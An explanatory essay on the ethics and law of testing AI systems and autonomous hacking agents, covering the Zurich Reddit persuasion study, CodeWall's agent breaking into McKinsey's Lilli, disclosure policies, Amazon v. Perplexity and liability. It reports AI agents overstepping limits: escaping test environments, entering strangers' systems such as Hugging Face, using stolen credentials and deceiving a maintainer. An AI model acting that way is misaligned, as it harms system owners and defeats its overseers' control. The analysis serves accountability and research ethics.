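The researchers were right that a warning would have affected the result, but they had alternatives. They could have invited maintainers to join a study in which a few patches over the following year might contain deliberate flaws. People can't stay on high alert for a year, so much of the surprise would have remained. The researchers could also have told the project's leaders about the test and let them stop it if necessary, like the control team in a bank's covert test. But the leaders' consent would have been a weaker justification than a bank's, because they would have been agreeing on behalf of volunteers rather than employees.

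AISI's agent later did much the same to another maintainer. Nobody had planned this, so no one was ready to tell him the truth when he grew suspicious.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

Change My View is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, which gives researchers a convenient measure of persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, posing as ordinary members, posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

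The researchers compared three ways of writing the comments. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also saw another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts, so that the comment could appeal to that person. For the third, they trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. Some of the accounts posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the forum's users had given informed consent.

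A university ethics committee had assessed the plan in April 2024. Its advice, which wasn't binding, was that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators reported that the researchers had originally described arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

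The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. The moderators called the study psychological manipulation and filed a complaint with the university. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to study AI persuasion without experimenting on its members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

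In their defence, the researchers said a realistic test required people not to know about it. A person had checked every comment before it was posted, and the researchers believed the public benefited from learning how persuasive such comments could be. They reported in their draft that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially saw no reason to suppress the results because it considered the risks minimal, but the researchers decided not to publish them. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

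The argument that participants had to be unaware is stronger here than in the Minnesota case. Someone who knows that a particular comment may come from an AI will read it differently, and OpenAI's method of having people rate the arguments offline doesn't measure whether anyone changes their own mind. This justifies hiding which comments came from an AI, but not inventing a rape survivor, which could hurt a real survivor who replied. The researchers could have recruited members willing to see some AI comments over several months and told them afterwards which comments those were.

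The moderators could have agreed to host such a study and set limits on it, but they couldn't have consented on behalf of individual members to researchers profiling them. The members had come to discuss their opinions and probably expected to be talking to people.

Both studies went through ethics review, but the reviews did little to protect anyone. The Minnesota review came too late and used a narrow definition of human research, and the Zurich committee could not enforce its advice. Kenneally and Dittrich had warned that boards with limited computing expertise might wrongly exempt risky studies or give them only a quick review. A better process would involve someone who knows the community under study, such as a Linux developer or a forum moderator, and require a new review when the design changes.

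### Permission published in advance

Some owners give permission in advance to anyone who follows their published conditions. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets rules for how outsiders may look for and report flaws, and a bug bounty also pays for useful reports. Whether an autonomous agent is covered depends on the wording of the policy or bounty terms.

The wording of disclosure policies varies widely. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of NCC Group, a security company, is "not an invitation to actively scan" the company's systems and forbids automated vulnerability scanners. An agent that searches for flaws on its own would probably break that rule. Britain's Heritage Fund forbids high-intensity scanning tools and access to significant amounts of data, so it might allow a slow and careful agent.

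Google's *Creating Your VDP*, a guide for organisations writing a vulnerability disclosure policy, suggests telling researchers to test only their own accounts and to ask before testing further if a flaw might expose other users' data. MCC, a US foreign aid agency, requires testers to stop and report as soon as they discover exposed nonpublic data. It lists the web addresses in scope and excludes all others, including its vendors' systems. The consulting firm BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* likewise exclude any third party's systems and data.

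Because of such exclusions, a team testing the shop's assistant would have to check the developer's and the host's policies as well as the shop's. It can't rely on a bug bounty platform's default guidelines either, since an individual programme's policy overrides them under HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions*.

An agent can obey a rule to stop at real data only if it recognises the data as real, and some models failed to recognise it in the incidents of 2026. The harness can help by pausing the run whenever a response looks like a database record, until a person checks it. If an agent can't reliably follow a policy's conditions, the policy doesn't cover it, even if the policy never mentions AI.

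Owners also wrote their invitations expecting a certain number of testers, and they may be unable to cope with many more reports even if they welcome each one individually. Happe and colleagues describe the case of cURL, a widely used data transfer program whose bug bounty attracted a flood of AI-generated reports. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term rate of about 15% to 5% in 2025, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The quality of AI-assisted reports later improved so much that maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones.

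### CodeWall's test of McKinsey

In February 2026, an AI agent from CodeWall, a security start-up, found a serious flaw in Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built for its staff. McKinsey confirmed the flaw to The Stack and said it had fixed the problem within hours.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs can send Lilli requests. Of these, 22 required no login, and one of those was vulnerable to SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands into an ordinary request. The agent refined its request fifteen times, guided by the database's error messages, until it received live data. CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database.

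It is unclear how much data the agent took. CodeWall's post lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files as accessible. ECO's *Hacker invadiu ‘chatbot’ interno da McKinsey e identificou documentos sensíveis* (2026) reports that CodeWall claims to have downloaded the messages but had access only to the file names. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, describes the flaw as credible but notes that CodeWall offers no proof of these totals and doesn't distinguish the data the agent could have reached from the data it retrieved. McKinsey told The Stack that an investigation had found no evidence of access to client data, which leaves open whether the agent read data about McKinsey's own employees.

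Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, asked a model to identify well-known organisations with public disclosure policies, and it chose McKinsey. He told The Stack that CodeWall followed McKinsey's policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization" to test within its guidelines. The commentary argues that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database. It adds that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting had confirmed that Lilli was in scope.

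Price also said he requested safe harbour, a promise not to take action against the researchers, when he reported the flaw. By then the agent had already been in the database. By his account, McKinsey's staff corrected a draft of CodeWall's post and agreed to the publication date. Such cooperation afterwards doesn't show that McKinsey had given permission beforehand.

CodeWall's own description makes it hard to accept its claim that it accessed only the minimum necessary to confirm each flaw and its impact. The agent carried on after the first real employee identifier appeared, and combined the injection with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories. Under a policy like MCC's, it should have stopped at the first nonpublic record, but CodeWall had no human in the loop to make that decision.

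Even clear permission from McKinsey would have had limits. The firm could perhaps let a tester see what its employees search for at work, but consultants also used Lilli to discuss clients' business, and those clients had presumably not agreed to let an outsider's agent read about it.

### What researchers report

Of the 54 papers on hacking agents that Happe and Cito reviewed, 57% acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. They counted three kinds: disclosing a flaw to the vendor or a bypass to the model's provider, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

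That definition is fairly strict. Half of the papers released neither code nor offensive prompts, which makes misuse harder, but few gave security as the reason. When Happe and Cito counted every paper that didn't release its code or that gave general security advice, the share with countermeasures rose to 70%. The 15% concerns misuse by others after publication, so it doesn't show that the experiments themselves were dangerous.

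Nine papers used tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider. The provider is a party to such a test, and a report could help it fix the safeguards. Happe and Cito recommend disclosing these bypasses like any other security flaw.

Happe and Cito also flagged nine papers for not mentioning an ethics review that might have been appropriate. Five involved human participants or other people's systems, and the other four were the papers whose agents reached a practice system over the public internet. Another paper described an ethical screening that found no need for a full review. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board in all these situations, even when the people or owners involved have consented.

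One of the two researchers scored the papers using a shared set of criteria. Two AI models then scored them separately, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. The researchers could judge only what the papers reported, and they treated a missing statement as a gap in reporting. Some of the nine teams may have consulted an ethics board without saying so.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, which might improve matters. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now require a titled ethics section, which only 37% of the papers had. USENIX also expects authors to identify who could be affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. Only 7% of the papers documented how the harms were weighed and the decision made. But Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will get authors to act on the dangers they recognise, because authors can satisfy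 most of the requirements by describing the danger well.

Happe and colleagues make more practical recommendations. They want a person to oversee any hacking agent that operates outside a contained test environment, oversight that CodeWall's agent lacked. They also want researchers to disclose flaws responsibly, whether a person or an AI found them, to log what the agent does, and to name the exact model versions. They recommend publishing a safety review of the harness that lists which actions it should refuse and which it can't reliably prevent. In their publications, researchers should also assess whether the work helps defenders more than attackers and whether anyone could withdraw the tool after its release.

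Having a person approve each attack an AI agent makes helps well-meaning researchers avoid accidents, but a malicious user can approve every attack. It also doesn't replace the system owner's consent, since the person supervising the agent usually works for the researchers.

### Companies that would refuse

Requiring researchers to get a company's consent lets the company block research that might embarrass it. Companies with the most to hide are likely to refuse, so the public learns only about those confident enough to agree.

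Suppose 100 companies run similar AI assistants. Forty agree to a test, and 10% of those have a serious flaw. The other 60 refuse, and 40% of them have such a flaw. Researchers who test only the willing companies report a rate of 10%, when the true rate is 28%. Customers of the other 60 companies have no way to know that their risk is four times the reported rate.

Asking for consent can also spoil research on how a company treats people. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Employers who knew about the test would probably have behaved better. Researchers might reasonably want to run the same kind of test on an AI system that screens job applicants.

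The McKinsey case also supports this argument. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. If CodeWall had asked for permission and McKinsey had refused, a criminal might have found the flaw first.

Kenneally and Dittrich write that beneficial research might be impossible if researchers needed everyone involved to agree. They also consider it undesirable to proceed with risky research when the people involved don't know about it, because this may increase the potential for harm.

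The objection is convincing for tests that put only the company's reputation at risk. For example, a researcher can open an ordinary account, ask an assistant questions, submit invented CVs and publish the results. Consent exists to protect people from harm and intrusion, and a company has a much weaker claim to protection from criticism. Such a study could plausibly meet the four conditions for a waiver if the researchers keep the number of requests low and use no real person's data. The company's terms of service may still forbid the study, which is a legal question.

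The objection is much weaker for a break-in, because the company's customers would also have to agree. The company may be selfish to refuse a test, but its customers, whose records the agent would read, haven't refused anything. Researchers who override the company's decision for the public's benefit would also be overriding the customers' interests without asking them.

When a company refuses to allow tests, some flaws in its internal systems will therefore stay hidden for longer. Its clients can reduce the problem by requiring independent tests in their contracts, and a regulator with inspection powers can order a test without the company's agreement. Both options are slow, and neither helps if the clients and the regulator don't know the system exists.

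Researchers may also lose less by respecting consent than the McKinsey case suggests. CodeWall's agent recognised the likely flaw when its own field names appeared in the database's error messages, before it had extracted any live data. Price could have reported it then and asked whether to continue. A company might dismiss a report with so little evidence, but McKinsey acknowledged CodeWall's email and blocked the exposed endpoints the day after receiving it, when it had only a high-level summary.

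## What the law says about testing without permission

Paul Price's claim that McKinsey's disclosure policy gave CodeWall "explicit authorization" is a legal claim as well as an ethical one. Liability under computer crime laws usually depends on whether someone entered a system without authorisation. Legislators wrote the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, and the main British one, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, with human intruders in mind.

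### Access without authorisation

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond the access one has, and obtain information from it. In practice the Act covers any computer connected to the internet. The victim can also sue, but must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The cost of investigating a break-in counts towards that sum, so a test that damages nothing can still reach it.

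In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a police database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database and his motive didn't matter. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that people exceed their access when they get into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting public data from a website is not access without authorisation.

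Researchers whose shopping agent slowly reads public product pages therefore run little risk under the CFAA, but if the agent logs in with a stolen password, it is accessing the system without authorization. Hidden instructions that make a shop's AI assistant reveal other customers' orders are harder to classify, because the researchers use a text box open to everyone but get data the shop keeps from them. A court could well treat that as accessing an off-limits part of the system.

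The British Act is more explicit about permission. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt needn't succeed or be aimed at a particular computer. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one.

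### Why notice does not supply permission

Under the British definition, emailing a system owner before an attack does not give the researcher consent. The CFAA doesn't define authorisation, but researchers can't use advance notice to grant themselves a permission that is the owner's to give. Courts sometimes infer consent from how people behave, for instance if an owner has knowingly tolerated the same scans for years, but one unanswered email is much weaker evidence.

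Giving notice can even weaken the researcher's legal position, because it shows that the researcher knew whom to ask and gives the owner a chance to refuse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter broke the CFAA, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A researcher who announces a test, is refused and goes ahead anyway would be in a similar position.

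Notice may still count in the researcher's favour when a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harming anyone, and the results must be used mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. Legal News (2022) reports that if the section advises against charges, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need the deputy's approval.

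The department also ruled out charges in several situations connected with *Van Buren*, such as opening fictional accounts on a hiring website, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. A researcher who sends invented CVs to an AI recruiter should therefore be fairly safe from federal charges, even if the website's terms forbid it.

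But a defendant can't rely on the policy in court, as lawyers pointed out in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022). It doesn't affect civil lawsuits, and it doesn't bind prosecutors abroad or in US states, which have their own computer crime laws. Britain's Act, for example, can apply when either the attacker or the target computer is in Britain. A future administration could also replace the policy without Congress, since it is only an instruction to the department's staff.

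The policy fits some AI research poorly. A model that gives dangerous medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly may have no "security flaw" in the usual sense, so a researcher who bypasses its safeguards to show this can't be sure the policy applies. The policy also fits the 2026 incidents poorly, because the testers were studying their own models, not the security of the companies whose systems the agents entered.

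A defence written into law protects researchers better than a prosecutor's policy, because a court has to apply it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a researcher in Britain depends on the owner's consent or on a prosecutor deciding that prosecution isn't in the public interest.

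Portugal adopted such a protection in December 2025. Researchers there must aim only to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, do no more than necessary, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not seek payment beyond their normal professional pay, install malware, steal passwords, trick people or disrupt the service. Belgium has protected researchers on broadly similar terms since 2023. An agent working under the Portuguese rules would need strict technical limits, because several of the agents in the 2026 incidents used stolen credentials or malicious code as soon as these seemed useful.

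### What a company can waive

Researchers who test commercial AI models also risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour protects researchers from account suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to offer because companies can't easily distinguish a criminal from a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers so that companies don't choose who evaluates them.

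*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. The shared system would help with attacks such as Zendel and colleagues' fake safety warnings, which worked on several companies' products.

Some companies now offer researchers limited legal protection. Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI treats security research that follows its rules as authorised and promises not to take legal action. HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, not to sue, and to waive terms of service that would forbid the work. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls.

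A company can waive its own right to sue a researcher, its right to close their account and any contract terms that prohibit the research. The waiver doesn't cover claims that belong to its customers, its cloud provider or a stranger whose server the agent enters, and only the state can promise not to prosecute.

The company's permission affects a prosecution indirectly if it comes before the test, because the access is then authorised and the offence requires unauthorised access. Permission given afterwards doesn't make the earlier access authorised. If a researcher asks for safe harbour when reporting a break-in, as Price did, the company can agree not to sue and can tell prosecutors that it doesn't object, but they may still bring a case.

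### When the user agrees and the owner objects

Researchers could test an agent without asking the shop for permission by recruiting shoppers who let the agent use their accounts. Amazon and Perplexity are in court over a commercial version of this, Perplexity's web browser Comet, which has an AI assistant that can shop for its user.

In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. Amazon said it had blocked Comet in August 2025, and that Perplexity had released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon hadn't authorised Comet's access, regardless of what users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

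The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026, holding that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It didn't hold that a user's permission overrides the owner's objection. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

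McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users into criminals. They wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their decision concerned a temporary order, so they were judging who was likely to win on the evidence so far. Cooley notes that a company might still be liable if it controls its agent more closely or if its servers contact the website directly.

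The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which can be a serious threat. Ropes & Gray notes that after winning on the CFAA, hiQ lost to LinkedIn for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Volunteers in a research project would face the same question and should know about it before they agree to take part.

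Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

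At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's employees did might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Perplexity can't answer such a claim by pointing out that its assistant is a tool, because the claim is about people's actions. By 1 December the judge had cut part of the lawsuit and allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

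For now, an AI company in the western states has a good defence under the CFAA if its agent works through the user's own computer. No appeals court has decided what happens when the agent runs on the company's servers and the website's owner objects. *Power Ventures* suggests that the user's permission wouldn't be enough. A research team that runs its agent on a university server and logs in to volunteers' accounts would be closer to the defendant in *Power Ventures* than to Perplexity.

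### When an agent enters a system nobody chose

Unlike Perplexity's users, who chose to shop at Amazon, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Lawyers who have written about the 2026 incidents broadly agree that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. Alston & Bird (2026) and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* both make this point and add that the case is more complicated because no human directed the attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same difficulty about Anthropic's incidents.

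A court would first have to decide who accessed the victim's computer. The Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool helps a company testing its own models less than it helped Perplexity. If the person using the tool is the one who gains access, then in a test the tester gains access. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents on its own systems, with no customer in between. The judges limited their ruling to Perplexity's product, so they did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to a company testing its own models.

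The law is harder to apply when two companies run a test together. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, could each argue that the other was responsible for the open connection.

The court would then have to decide what the tester intended. Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, so accidents usually aren't crimes, as Just Security explains. At the hearing in the Perplexity case, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. If an agent is only a tool, its plans don't count as intent, and prosecutors have to show that a person had it.

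Schneier (2026) asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why OpenAI hasn't faced charges, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread between computers and crashed many of them. He said he hadn't meant to do damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because he had intended the access and the law didn't require him to intend the damage.

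The main difference is probably that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI put its agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them from doing so. A tester who told an agent to break into whatever it could find on the internet would be much closer to Morris.

What staff know can also change during a test. OpenAI, for example, resumed its cyber evaluations in July despite earlier warnings. US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI says the people involved misread the warnings, which is different from deliberately avoiding confirmation, but a prosecutor wouldn't have to accept that account.

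The table applies the wording of the two Acts to a tester whose agent breaks into a stranger's system.

| What the tester thought | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | UK Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meant the agent to enter systems without permission | A crime, if the other conditions hold | A crime, even if the agent failed to get in |
| Knew of a serious risk and ran the test anyway | Probably not a crime, because the access itself must be intentional; no court has ruled on an AI agent | Not enough for the basic offence; recklessness about damage counts only if the tester also knew the act was unauthorised |
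| Should have noticed the risk but didn't | Not a crime | Not a crime |

The middle distinction can be a fine one. AISI had knowingly accepted the risk of open internet access, but accepting a risk that an agent will misbehave isn't the same as intending it to attack a software project. As incidents accumulate, though, a tester who repeats the same set-up will find it harder to say that the result was unexpected.

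The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence could apply to a laboratory that ignored obvious warnings. It would need careful wording to avoid covering researchers who publish a security tool that someone else misuses.

### Whether carelessness is enough for a lawsuit

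Victims may have better prospects in a civil case, where carelessness can be enough. They would probably have to sue under ordinary negligence law, because the CFAA bars lawsuits under that Act for the negligent design of software. A victim would need to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The last may be difficult to show, because courts in Britain and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a break-in often causes little else.

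Government guidance now makes it easier to argue about what counts as reasonable care. According to National Law Review, the American agencies' voluntary practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether an AI developer behaved reasonably. If they do, a tester who never checked for an open internet connection would have trouble explaining why. The guidance came out after the summer's incidents, so it is weaker evidence of what a careful tester should have done in July.

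Lowenstein Sandler points out that a victim also has to prove what happened, mostly from evidence the tester holds. A US court can order a company to hand over its records, but only after the victim has learned enough to sue.

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating anything an AI does as an act of the company deploying it. If an offence depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. The essay argues that the party best able to prevent harm will invest in doing so only if it can't escape blame by following procedures.

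The incentive is sound, but the part about intent would be very hard to apply. Even Anthropic, with full access to Mythos 5, couldn't establish what the model believed about its targets. A court would have less evidence, and opposing experts would disagree about it. A simpler version would make the tester pay for the damage whatever anyone intended, as some legal systems already do for dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove carelessness, and criminal law could still require a guilty human mind.

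### Investigations so far

Hugging Face may not bring the first case to test these arguments. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the company had contacted the FBI before it learned whose agents had attacked it. Delangue's decision doesn't bind prosecutors or the other organisations whose accounts the agents entered. Mishcon de Reya says it is unclear whether OpenAI will face any legal consequences.

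Australia, where OpenAI was slow to report a breach, is moving to make incident reports compulsory, according to ASPI. A reporting duty would let victims and investigators act sooner, though it wouldn't settle who is liable.
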